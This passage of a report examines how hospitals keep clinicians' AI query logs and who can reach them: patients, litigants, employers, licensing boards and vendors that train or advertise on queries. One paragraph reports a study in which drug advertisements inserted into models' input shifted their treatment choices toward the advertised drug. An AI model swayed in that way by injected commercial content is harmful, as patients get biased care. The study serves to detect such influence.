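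A corridor chat, however, leaves no record to hand over. HHS says that hospitals must provide existing information on request but don't have to create new information. The hospital's retention setting therefore largely determines what a patient can get, which may be nothing under zero data retention or months of conversation under the Enterprise default.

Several other facts could defeat his claim:

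- If the question doesn't identify him, it isn't PHI and falls outside the definition.
- If the physician used a personal account, the vendor probably holds the log for her and not for the hospital, unless she owns the practice. Patients may therefore have the weakest access where the hospital had the least control.
- Records that the hospital uses only to check quality or safety are generally outside the set. Holland & Hart's *HIPAA Patient Access and Designated Record Sets* quotes the government's examples, which include peer review files and evaluations of practitioners' performance. A copy of the query in a safety-monitoring database might qualify, although the patient keeps his right to the underlying information in his chart.

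HHS's guidance on patients' right to see their records, last reviewed in August 2025, mentions neither AI queries nor recordings of visits. Hospitals still have to decide whether to include them, because HIPAA requires hospitals to document which record sets patients can see, as Bricker notes. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* (2026) advises them to state whether audio and draft transcripts from ambient scribes are included.

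Europeans have a broader right, because the GDPR lets people obtain their personal data whether or not anyone used them to make a decision. A patient in Lyon can therefore obtain a query that identifies them if the hospital still has it. Access logs are a partial exception. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but normally not their names.

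### Raphael v. Mantei

An American court has ruled on a related question, whether a patient can demand the recording that an ambient scribe made of her visit. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* suggests that similar lawsuits may follow. The fullest public account is Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, published by the AMA, which had joined a brief supporting the clinic.

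Gail Renee Raphael had a telehealth visit in March 2026 with her primary care doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State. They discussed the doctor's unsuccessful attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and at the end the doctor said she was withdrawing from Raphael's care. The clinic's scribe, an outside company's product called DAX, recorded the conversation. Raphael asked for the recording and later went to Clark County Superior Court to seek a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before a full trial.

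Washington's Uniform Health Care Information Act gives patients a right to examine or copy their recorded health care information within 15 working days of a written request. A provider may refuse if it reasonably concludes that the information was compiled, and is used, "solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes". The clinic relied on the exception for administrative purposes.

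The AMA and the state's medical and hospital associations argued that a recording is like dictation or a doctor's handwritten jottings, a temporary aid to writing the note. They said that only the final note reflects the physician's professional judgement or serves the patient's care, and that giving patients the raw material would extend the statute to a new kind of preliminary, machine-made record. Their position may also protect privacy, because if recordings counted as medical records, clinics might have to keep them for years, including everything a patient's spouse said in the background.

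The wording supports Raphael's side at least as well. The Washington State Legislature defined health care information to include information "whether oral or recorded in any form or medium", which fits an audio file of a medical visit well. The exception also contains the word "solely", and a recording made mainly to produce the chart note is arguably part of making the medical record rather than office administration. It would be strange to treat the note as a health record but the recorded conversation it came from as administrative.

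The recording's lack of professional judgement is also a weak reason to withhold it, since X-rays and laboratory results contain none either, and HHS lists both among the things patients may see under federal law. The comparison with dictation is also imperfect, because dictation holds the doctor's account of the visit while the recording holds the patient's own words. If the two disagree about what happened, the edited note gives only one side's version, which is presumably why the woman, whose doctor had just dropped her, asked for the recording. The state legislature's reasons for the law also included a finding that providers need patients' "full trust and confidence". That finding concerns improper disclosure, so it supports her only indirectly, but a clinic is unlikely to gain a patient's trust if it records her and then refuses her the recording.

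The court sided with the clinic on 7 August 2026, holding that the recording was exempt because it served an "administrative purpose". It took the ordinary meaning of that term to be the internal operation or use of an institution, and found that helping physicians write up a visit qualifies.

The ruling is a trial court's order about one clinic, and other judges, including those in Washington, can disagree with it. It interprets an exception in state law that HIPAA doesn't share. Under HIPAA, the patient's right to the recording would depend on whether the clinic used it to make decisions about her, and a state law cannot take away access that federal law grants. Patients can't sue under HIPAA, so she would have to complain to HHS. The judge also didn't decide whether an opposing lawyer could obtain such a recording in a lawsuit.

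It reassures hospitals even less about queries. A scribe's recording helps a doctor write down a decision she has already made or is making in conversation, but the emergency physician asked about lithium to choose a treatment, which is very hard to describe as solely administrative.

### Four ways to keep the firefighter's query

Suppose the physician asked her question, left the patient's lithium dose unchanged and told him to buy ibuprofen for a sore shoulder. Because she didn't prescribe it, no alert appeared. He came back six days later, confused and shaking, with a toxic level of lithium in his blood.

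The hospital's investigator has several possible explanations. The physician may have left the ibuprofen out of her query, or included it and received an answer that did not mention the danger. She may have overlooked a warning in the answer. Or she may have thought of the ibuprofen only after closing the app, in which case the tool had little to do with the error. How much the investigator can find out depends on what the hospital kept.

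| What the hospital kept | What the investigator can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Everything: query, answer, sources, software version | Whether she mentioned ibuprofen and whether the answer warned her | How much of the answer she read |
| A short summary in the chart | What she took from the answer and why she left the dose alone | Anything she didn't notice |
| Metadata only | That she consulted the tool at 2:14 a.m., and which version replied | What she asked and what it answered |
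| Nothing | What she remembers | Whether she used a tool at all, unless she says so |

Only the full text lets an investigator distinguish between all the explanations. The investigator can't recover it by asking the question again, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time and vendors replace their models every few months. The hospital could also use the full text to help other patients, by searching for similar questions and finding out whether anyone else had received the same bad advice. But keeping the full text creates a searchable store of patients' illnesses and clinicians' doubts, which a thief could copy and a court could order the hospital to produce.

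A summary in the chart might read: "Checked lithium dosing in this disease with an AI tool. It advised no change. Kidney function normal, dose continued." The average user in the *JAMA* study sent nearly 40 queries a month, so writing summaries at half a minute each would take about 20 minutes a month. The patient can read the summaries, and they are kept as long as the chart. But if the physician forgot the ibuprofen when she typed the question, she would probably forget it in the summary too, and a reader couldn't tell from its absence which of the two had happened.

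Metadata would let the hospital detect snooping and count how often its staff use the tool. In this case it might mislead, because an entry at 2:14 followed by a discharge at 2:20 looks as though the tool caused the error. OpenAI's safety metadata would not help, since a polite question with a wrong answer doesn't look like abuse.

Keeping no queries protects the firefighter's privacy best, but it is the worst policy for him if he is harmed, because the record of what was asked and answered is gone. It can also hurt the physician, who loses her evidence if she did mention the ibuprofen and the tool's answer was not to worry.

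A combination works better than any of the four alone. The vendor can run with zero data retention while the hospital keeps the full text on its own system for a short fixed period, then deletes the wording and keeps the metadata. Clinicians would write a summary only when an answer affected treatment. The right period depends on how long errors take to come to light. Lithium takes about five days to settle at a new level in the blood, so 30 days would have been enough here. A missed tumour may go unnoticed for years, and a hospital can hardly keep the full text of every query that long, so the investigator would have only the summary.

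## What clinicians risk when their queries are kept

If the hospital kept the emergency physician's question about lithium, it has a record of what she did not know at 2:14 a.m. and of the tool's answer. Charts rarely contain this, because doctors write their notes after deciding and leave out most of their doubts.

A lawyer for the firefighter would read the log to learn whether the clinician's lack of knowledge harmed him. Her employer might read it to judge her performance and whether she follows its rules. Her licensing body (in the United States, a state medical board) would use it to decide whether she is fit to practise. They have different powers to obtain the log, so a rule that keeps it from one of them may not keep it from the others.

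### How a lawsuit reaches the log

Suppose the firefighter sues over his lithium poisoning. During *discovery*, the stage before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, question witnesses under oath and subpoena outsiders such as the AI vendor. A request generally has to be relevant and proportionate to the case, and one for the clinician's query about his dose on the night in dispute easily qualifies. HIPAA would not prevent the disclosure. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* points out that the law permits disclosure under court orders and qualifying subpoenas, and here the patient himself is making the request.

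The physician could withhold the log only if a recognised protection covered it:

- *Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice.
- *Work product* covers material that someone prepares because of a lawsuit, whether under way or expected. It is weaker than privilege, because an opponent can overcome it by showing substantial need and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere.
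- *Physician-patient privilege* covers what a patient tells a doctor. It belongs to the patient, who in most states gives it up for the condition he sues over, so a doctor cannot use it against him.

### United States v. Heppner

The best-known ruling on AI chats came in the fraud prosecution of Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of cheating investors out of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not suggested this. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers claimed privilege because he had entered information they had given him, created the reports to use in talking to them, and later shared the contents with them.

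In *United States v. Heppner*, federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) sided with the government on each element of attorney-client privilege. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff found that Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice, though he called this a closer question. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent. Heppner shared the chats with his lawyers afterwards, but giving a lawyer an unprivileged document does not make it privileged.

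Rakoff also rejected work-product protection. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports, and the reports did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when he wrote them, although they affected it later.

### Twenty million other people's chats

On confidentiality, Rakoff relied partly on an order in a copyright case in the same court. News organisations and authors suing OpenAI demanded ChatGPT logs. OpenAI proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations but then wanted to hand over only those involving the plaintiffs' works. Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce the whole sample on 5 January 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026).

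Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who made the order, had considered the users' privacy. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she relied on: cutting the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and a protective order limiting what the parties could do with the logs. According to Baker Donelson's *A Legal Framework for the Discoverability of AI*, Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but stressed that they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

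Most of these users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Some were presumably clinicians asking about patients, though any one conversation had at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the sample, and lawyers looking for copied news articles have no interest in a patient's medication. The removal of names is less reassuring for patients, because a job and a rare disease can be enough to identify someone.

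Deleting a chat did not always keep it out of the case either. A May 2025 court order made OpenAI preserve conversations that users had deleted, and it stayed in force for more than four months. OpenAI said the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention, so the exposed doctors were those using consumer accounts. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of deleting logs.

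### Judges who protected AI chats

Several judges have refused to let opponents see what someone typed into an AI tool while preparing a case. Haynes Boone's *Generative AI in Litigation* (2026) compares the earlier rulings, and Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) covers the two June rulings.

| Case | Who typed | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
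| *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, federal court in California, August 2024 | The plaintiffs' lawyers | Protected | The prompts reflected the lawyers' thinking |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court in Michigan, February 2026 | An employee suing without a lawyer | Protected | ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, so using it did not waive protection |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court in Colorado, March 2026 | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Could claim protection | People can reasonably expect some privacy even when a company stores their chats |
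| *Tate Group v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, 3 June 2026 | The principal of a company that had lawyers | Protected | The Texas rule covers material that a party prepares itself |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York trial court, 4 June 2026 | A defendant without a lawyer | Judge quashed the subpoena to OpenAI | Same reasoning as *Morgan* |

The Texas ruling is the hardest to reconcile with *Heppner*, because the man who used ChatGPT had lawyers and was not acting as a lawyer himself. Judge Grant Dorfman reasoned that Texas defines work product more broadly than the federal law Rakoff applied. He still ordered the company to disclose any discovery documents and work product that it had shared with ChatGPT. A doctor who pasted a patient's chart into a chatbot to plan her defence might therefore keep her questions private but have to disclose what she had pasted.

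In New York, Fischer (2026) stated the test in *Assini v Hayward* as whether someone prepared the material "solely in anticipation of litigation". The word "solely" matters a great deal for clinicians, because a doctor who looks something up after a bad outcome usually has several reasons, including the care of the next patient.

Doctors who testify as experts in malpractice cases get less protection for their AI use. In November 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut upheld an order requiring an environmental group to disclose the prompts that its expert in a pollution lawsuit, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, and her team had used to produce her report. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that Oreskes's research assistant had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to filter documents. The judge, Vernon Oliver, held that the prompts that determined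 which documents she read were part of "the basis" for her opinions, which federal rules require experts to disclose. The group had told the other side that nobody stored the experimental prompts, and it has until 18 December to comply. A physician who uses an AI tool to choose the studies behind her testimony should keep her prompts.

### A question asked at the bedside

None of these rulings would protect the physician's question about lithium. She was not consulting a lawyer, and she asked in order to treat a patient who had not yet come to harm. Even the Texas rule protects only material prepared in anticipation of litigation.

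The malpractice insurer ProAssurance reached much the same conclusion in June. *AI and Privilege* (2026) describes *Heppner* as settled law applied to a new tool, because plaintiffs have for decades been able to ask about a clinician's literature reviews and UpToDate searches. It extends the point to closed AI systems that hospitals run for their own staff. Clinicians may not expect this if their hospital has told them its tool is private. A closed system resolves Rakoff's objection about the privacy policy, but the tool is still not a lawyer, and no lawyer told the physician to use it. A business associate agreement protects patient information from outsiders, but it does not protect the doctor's queries from the patient's lawyer.

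ProAssurance also advises clinicians worried about a lawsuit not to research the matter on any platform until they have reported it and have defence counsel directing the research. Its claim that independent research is never work product is probably too broad. The federal and Texas rules for civil cases cover material prepared "by or for" a party, and *Heppner* was a criminal case.

The advice also shouldn't stop clinicians from looking up what they need to treat patients, a limit ProAssurance doesn't state. When the firefighter comes back confused and shaking, his doctors have to look up how to treat him, however a lawyer might later interpret the search. And a physician who has just discovered that she overlooked the danger of combining ibuprofen with lithium should read about it before she sees her next patient on lithium.

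No published malpractice ruling appears to address a demand for a clinician's AI queries. ProAssurance predicts that plaintiffs' lawyers will routinely ask for them but cites no case in which one has. The lack of rulings doesn't prove much, because lawyers usually settle document requests without a judge, and lawsuits over care given in 2025 or 2026 may take years to reach a judge. The closest published dispute is *Raphael v. Mantei*, in which a patient failed to obtain the recording of her own visit.

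### What the log would prove

The standard in malpractice law is what a reasonable doctor would have done. An emergency physician is not expected to know how a rare disease affects lithium, but a careful one would check. The query log could therefore help either side, depending on what it contains.

| Did she mention ibuprofen? | Did the answer warn her? | Likely effect on her case |
|---|---|---|
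| Yes | Yes | Very damaging, because she received the warning and still told him to buy it |
| Yes | No | Helpful, because she asked the right question, though a lawyer will ask why she relied on the tool for a well-known interaction |
| No | Yes | Damaging, because the warning was on her screen even if she never read it |
| No | No | Mixed, because she took care over the dose but apparently not over the painkiller |

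A log can also settle whether she checked at all, which otherwise depends on her memory against a grieving or angry patient's suspicion.

Once a clinician or her hospital expects a lawsuit, they must preserve relevant records, including her conversations with AI tools, even if those conversations hurt her case. If she deliberately destroys a conversation to keep it from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable to her, and state courts have similar sanctions. Deleting conversations on a fixed schedule before anyone expects a claim is generally lawful.

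### What an employer can see

Hospitals already know a lot about their staff from the electronic record's audit log, which typically shows which charts a physician opened and what she did in each. A hospital could use it to tell whether she looked at a patient's kidney result before discharging him, and whether she edited her note after he came back.

The same data show how clinicians spend their day. In *Tethered to the EHR* (2017), Brian Arndt and colleagues used logs to calculate that 142 family physicians in Wisconsin spent 5.9 hours of an 11.4-hour workday in the electronic record.

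An AI workspace can also show an employer the doctor's reasoning, and how much the employer sees depends on the tool. OpenAI offers ChatGPT Enterprise customers an interface that lets their compliance software copy the text of conversations. A hospital that runs its own model can read whatever it chooses to store. If the doctor uses a personal OpenEvidence account on her phone, the hospital sees at most that a device on its network visited the site. The tools that best protect her patients' data therefore give her the least privacy from her employer.

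Good evidence shows that monitoring changes the behaviour of hospital staff who are breaking a rule. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (2022) followed 444 employees of a large academic medical centre who had opened patients' records without authorisation. About half received an automatic email saying the hospital had noticed. Roughly 2% of those who got the email did it again, compared with about 40% of the others.

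That effect is large, but it concerns snooping, which hospitals want to stop. There seems to be no comparable test of whether clinicians ask fewer or vaguer questions when their employer can read them. If they do react, the most likely reaction is probably to ask the same question on a personal phone, which means more unapproved use and more patient details outside the hospital's control. A hospital could reduce that risk by promising to read the text of queries only to investigate harm or suspected misuse, and never to appraise performance.

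European law gives clinicians some protection. A log that names the physician contains the physician's personal data as well as the patient's, so the hospital needs a lawful purpose to read it. German law also gives elected works councils a say over any technical system that can monitor staff. But a Hamburg labour court held in January 2024 that a works council had no such right when staff used ChatGPT through their own browser accounts, because the employer could not see the data. American hospitals have the same gap, since nobody oversees the tools that clinicians choose for themselves.

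### What a licensing body can see

A medical board normally looks at one doctor's work only after a complaint or a report. It can then demand records, and HIPAA lets hospitals give patient information to oversight agencies without the patient's permission. The account used for a query may include a number linked to the doctor's licence, which leaves little doubt about who asked.

A saved query that reveals one gap in a doctor's knowledge would hardly show that she is unfit to practise. The log could hurt her more if it showed that she had typed patients' names into a consumer chatbot, which is a breach of confidentiality even if her care was good. A medical board could also be interested in questions about her own health, which she might well type into the same chatbot.

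Doctors' AI queries resemble the reflective notes that trainees write about their mistakes, because both record in a doctor's own words what she did not know. British doctors have already argued over whether such notes can be used against them. In 2015 an English jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy in her care died. Many doctors came to believe that prosecutors had used her reflective notes. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, said that her training portfolio was not in evidence. The fear persisted, and in 2018 a government-commissioned review led by Norman Williams recommended that the doctors' regulator lose its power to demand reflective material.

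### The argument for a protected space

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an "AI privilege" for people who confide in chatbots. Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona legislator, gave the usual reason for such a privilege, which is that the best medical treatment requires "a full and frank conversation", including about things people may have done wrong (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*).

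The argument for legally protecting clinicians' queries assumes that candid questions improve care, that the risk of exposure deters clinicians from asking them, that legal protection would lead them to ask again, and that the benefit would outweigh the loss of evidence to courts.

Candid questions probably improve care, although the direct evidence is thin. The *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence did not measure benefit, and the trial by Goh and colleagues found little gain from consulting GPT-4. But the claim holds as long as an unsure doctor does better to ask than to guess, which few people would dispute.

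The weakest argument is that exposure deters clinicians from searching. If ProAssurance is right, lawyers have been able to ask about doctors' UpToDate searches for decades, and doctors kept searching. OpenEvidence still had hundreds of thousands of monthly users in June 2026, four months after *Heppner*. Most of them have probably never heard of the case, so a well-publicised malpractice verdict decided by an AI log could still change their habits. People sometimes avoid subjects when they feel watched. Jon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance.

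The US Supreme Court was not persuaded by a similar prediction in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). A professor who had been refused tenure complained of discrimination, and the university argued that disclosing colleagues' confidential assessments would make future ones less frank. The Court unanimously refused to treat the assessments as privileged, reasoning that some assessors might instead support their judgements with specific examples. Doctors might likewise respond by asking more careful questions. The comparison is imperfect because a university can require a colleague to write an assessment, whereas nobody can make a doctor admit that she is unsure.

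Legal protection for stored queries would bring back the questions doctors had stopped asking, but only if doctors trusted it. The US Supreme Court has said that an uncertain privilege is little better than none, and the closest existing protection is quite uncertain. It comes from federal and state laws that shield peer review, in which a hospital's doctors examine one another's work, and reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations.

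Tan collected conflicting rulings from around 2018 on whether hospital records are protected from disclosure. An Illinois appeals court protected an incident report about a patient who died after her blood sugar fell, because the hospital had sent it to a patient safety organisation. Florida's Supreme Court refused to protect reports that state law already required. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a hospital could not withhold an emergency physician's performance file, because an outside contractor employed him. Many American emergency physicians work for contractors, and they cannot predict during a shift how a court would classify a question they ask an AI tool about lithium.

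A legal privilege for a doctor's AI queries would not keep the log of them from her employer, and a medical board might get it too. A lawyer could still ask her under oath whether she knew that ibuprofen raises lithium levels, because privilege normally protects what someone said in a communication, not the facts she knew.

**The gain from confidentiality outweighs the lost evidence.** The best precedent for this claim is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). A police officer had shot a man dead and then gone to counselling, and the man's family wanted the counsellor's notes. The Supreme Court kept the notes out of evidence. Nearly every state already recognised some privilege for psychotherapy, and clinicians agreed that treatment depended on confidentiality. The Court added that patients would not say such things without the privilege, so courts lost very little evidence by recognising it.

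That last point holds only if the risk of exposure stops doctors from asking. If it does, a privilege would not deprive courts of any evidence, because without it the queries would not be written. But doctors seem to ask anyway, in which case a privilege would withhold evidence from injured patients and bring little benefit. The firefighter would be one of those patients, since the query may be the only record from that night of what his doctor was thinking.

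One defense of peer-review privilege works much less well for clinical queries. In a Michigan case over a physician's credentialing file, the AMA argued that hospitals regularly lose malpractice suits without opening these files, because plaintiffs can still get everything else through ordinary discovery (Henry, in *Appellate court case puts peer-review protections in danger*). A clinical query is part of that "everything else". Hawaii's statute, which Tan quotes, protects a review committee's records but not those that a hospital makes in the regular course of business. It adds that an original source does not become immune merely because a committee looked at it.

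Existing law suggests a useful compromise. A hospital's review committee could read a month of queries about lithium, discuss frankly why three doctors had missed the same drug interaction, and protect its minutes from disclosure. The queries themselves would stay available to the patients they concerned.

The law professor Ira Robbins makes the most developed case against any AI privilege in *Against an AI Privilege*. He argues that recognised privileges share a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of secrecy on the person who receives the information, a protected purpose, and a public interest strong enough to justify losing evidence. He finds all four missing when ordinary people confide in chatbots.

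Clinicians using a hospital's tool do somewhat better on his test. A vendor that has signed a business associate agreement has an enforceable duty of confidentiality, at least towards the hospital, and a tool built for clinical questions has a fairly clear purpose. There is still no human relationship, but legislatures have protected peer-review committees without anything like the bond between lawyer and client, so that alone need not rule out a privilege. It is harder to show that a privilege would serve the public interest, because nobody has shown that clinicians need one before they will ask questions. The case is weaker still if the vendor mines queries for advertising, since it would be odd to keep the text from the patient's lawyer while the company uses it to sell drugs.

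Robbins prefers laws that limit how long companies keep sensitive chats and what they do with them. He would let judges decide what is disclosed, since they can redact documents, inspect them privately or restrict who sees them. This approach would probably give clinicians most of what they need. A judge could give the firefighter's lawyer the query about the firefighter and withhold the rest of the physician's log, which concerns other patients and the physician's doubts about other matters.

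Arizona came closest to going further. Kolodin's bill would have made a conversation with an AI privileged if the person would have had a privilege when seeking the same advice from a human professional (Arizona State Senate, *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410*, 2026). The House passed it 53 to 4 in February. A Senate committee held it in March, and it died in June (BillTrack50, 2026). The bill would have covered a patient who described his symptoms to a chatbot, but probably not his doctor's question about his lithium, because a doctor has no privilege of her own when she asks a pharmacist the same thing.

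## Using queries for training, advertising and research

The vendor that answered the emergency physician's question about lithium can read it in its own log without a subpoena. It could use the text to improve its software, train a model, sell advertising or publish a study. These are all *secondary uses*, meaning uses of data beyond the care for which someone collected them. The physician typed the firefighter's details to find him a safe dose, so even a later use that helps other patients is secondary.

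European law limits secondary use through the principle of *purpose limitation*. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and may not later process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, it must weigh how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and what safeguards it has added. Scientific research with proper safeguards counts as compatible. Article 9 also bans processing health data unless an exception applies.

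HIPAA has no general principle of this kind, but it requires the patient's written authorisation for most marketing and most sales of PHI. Research also needs authorisation unless a review board waives it. These requirements do not apply to de-identified text.

Purpose limitation also covers what a vendor does with information about the physician, whereas HIPAA protects only patients.

### Four uses of one question

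Suppose the vendor's engineers notice that answers about lithium often fail to mention its interaction with ibuprofen, and change the software so it always searches for drug interactions. This is product improvement, the easiest secondary use to defend. A clinician would expect a company to fix its mistakes, and a patient who knew about the query would probably expect it too, since hospitals review their own errors. But companies use the word "improve" for almost anything, including building a different product. Engineers also rarely need the patient's job or home town to find the fault.

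Training goes further, because it adjusts the model to fit the text. The company can delete a log, but it cannot easily remove what a model has learned from it. Some clinicians who use a free tool will guess that the company trains on their queries. Patients have much less reason to suspect this, because most don't know that a clinician typed a question about them.

Patients would not expect their illness to influence when a drug company advertises. A clinician who sees advertisements in the tool knows that somebody is paying for it, but she may not know whether the company chose an advertisement because of her specialty, her past questions or the patient in front of her.

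Research aims to produce knowledge that other people can check and use, as the *JAMA* study of OpenEvidence queries did. Patients at a teaching hospital might expect some research on their records, overseen by an ethics board, and researchers have long studied clinicians' habits. But companies can combine research with product development. In November 2026 Apple and OpenEvidence launched a study of what makes people trust health answers from AI, and Apple could use the findings in its products (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*). For a patient, it matters more whether an ethics board reviewed the project and whether the company will publish the results than whether the company calls it research.

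### What the vendors' terms allow

Vendors set out their own rules in terms and policies that they can change. OpenEvidence's terms for clinicians date from May 2025, and the company has separate terms for software developers who build on its service (OpenEvidence, 2024). Doximity's *Privacy Policy* (2026) took effect in January.

| Product | Patient information | Other queries | Data about the clinician |
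|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence, for clinicians | Handled under its BAA | It may "sell" non-personal data, including data from prompts | It promises not to give users' personal information to the buyers |
| OpenEvidence, for developers | Customers must not send PHI | It may use them to "develop, and improve" its services unless the customer opts out by email | Customers who process personal data must sign a data processing agreement |
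| Doximity | In its calling and messaging tools, used "solely to provide the associated services" | "We do not sell your prompts to third parties" | It may give sponsors her name, specialty and ZIP code when she engages with their content |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians | Only with a BAA that she has authority to sign | "Not used to train OpenAI's models" | No specific promise on its help page |

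OpenEvidence's clause on selling data covers information in a form that does not permit "any direct association with any specific individual", which is a weaker test than HIPAA's. The firefighter's description would probably meet it, even though his neighbours would recognise him. The stated purpose of licensing the data is to provide "user information on customers" who might want similar products, which is hard to reconcile with data that identify nobody.

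The company's privacy policy appears stricter. According to Wyse, it says that OpenEvidence doesn't share users' questions or conversations and doesn't train models on PHI. The review *OpenEvidence* gives the same account and dates the policy's latest version to 25 July 2026. The company could keep both sets of promises by selling only statistics, such as the number of physicians who asked about lithium last week, but the May 2025 terms do not limit it to statistics. The promise about training also covers only PHI, so it does not apply to the physician's question if that question does not legally identify the firefighter.

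The terms put much of the legal risk on the clinician. By entering patient details, she confirms that she has obtained every necessary consent, including from the patient and her employer, which she is unlikely to have done at two in the morning. MaineHealth tells its staff that the agreements individual clinicians accept on OpenEvidence do not cover the health system's data.

A hospital that signs for itself is in a stronger position, and this became easier in December 2026, when OpenEvidence began letting any US hospital connect the tool to its electronic record for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The offer includes a BAA with the institution, according to Pennic (2026), *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*. Before connecting its charts, a hospital should find out whether its clinicians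 will see advertisements and whether anything from the chart helps to select them. HIPAA would normally forbid the vendor to use PHI to select advertisements without the patient's authorisation.

Under the developer terms, permission is assumed unless the company building the software opts out. Neither the physician nor the firefighter has a say in that decision.

Doximity clearly promises not to sell prompts, but it can still use them. Its policy allows it to use members' information to improve its services and develop new tools, and to share de-identified data to "support commercial opportunities". Its strictest promise, which covers patient information, applies to communication tools such as its telephone dialler. Prompts to its AI tools fall under a different heading, so a patient described in a prompt would depend mainly on a BAA for protection.

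OpenAI makes the simplest promise on training, and it makes the same promise to hospitals that buy ChatGPT for Healthcare. The promise does not cover other companies' apps that a clinician connects to her account, which have their own terms. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) describes a service launched in November that helps US health systems advertise in the consumer version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Policy*, written for consumers, says that the company does not sell users' personal data, but this does not rule out selling advertising space.

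PrescriberPoint, another AI service for clinicians, goes furthest, stating in its terms that anything a user sends "will be deemed NOT to be confidential". A duty of confidentiality arises when someone accepts information in trust, so the company is trying to refuse the duty in advance. This may be effective against the clinician who agreed to the terms, but the patient did not agree to them, and the clinician still owes the patient a duty of confidentiality.

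### How an advertisement finds a question

A drug company can reach a doctor who is thinking about its drug without buying her question. This is how such advertising generally works, applied to the firefighter:

1. A company that makes a rival to lithium pays to reach emergency physicians and psychiatrists who ask about bipolar disorder.
2. The physician asks her question, and the vendor's software labels it "lithium", "bipolar disorder" and "kidney function".
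3. The software compares the labels and her specialty with the advertisers' requests, picks an advertisement and displays it.
4. The vendor reports to the drug company that its advertisement had, say, 4,000 views and 120 clicks.

The vendor has used the firefighter's illness to earn money, which fails the wider test of confidentiality, even though the drug company never sees the question and the vendor can truthfully say that it sold no queries. The advertisement can also leak information. If the physician clicks on it, the drug company can infer that the visitor asked about bipolar disorder, because only people who asked about it saw that advertisement. If the vendor also passes on names, as Doximity may when a member engages with sponsored content, the company learns which doctor it was and could send a sales representative to her.

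Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, explained in MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* that the company shows advertisements during the few seconds its software takes to compose an answer. According to the article, the company's privacy policy allows it to tailor the ads to a clinician's specialty and the topics she engages with. By February 2026, the company had passed $100 million in annualised revenue and was handling about 20 million conversations a month, or roughly 40 cents of revenue per conversation. An investor in the company told MedCity News that it gives drug companies "more precise targeting than other channels".

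Another worry is that advertisers could influence the answers. OpenEvidence (2024) rules this out in its advertising policy and describes the answer system and the advertising system as "fully unconnected". But the same policy allows contextual advertising, which matches advertisements to what the user is looking at, so some information about the user's activity must reach the advertising system. The important separation is that nothing about the advertisements reaches the model that writes the answers.

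A study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested what happens without that separation. Researchers gave 12 AI models 33 physician-written cases, with and without a labelled drug advertisement just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). In four cases they went from never choosing it to always choosing it. The options were often all medically reasonable, so a doctor reading one answer could not have noticed the influence. The researchers put the advertisement directly into the text the model read, so the study does not suggest that OpenEvidence's answers are biased. It does give hospitals a reason to ask for proof of the separation, such as a comparison of answers to the same questions with advertising on and off.

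Vendors can choose not to sell advertising. eMarketer's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* notes that UpToDate, which sells subscriptions, does not accept targeted drug advertisements. When a hospital pays for a tool, the vendor has one less reason to mine the queries, but it could still train on them.

### The trade in doctors' data, and Sorrell v. IMS Health

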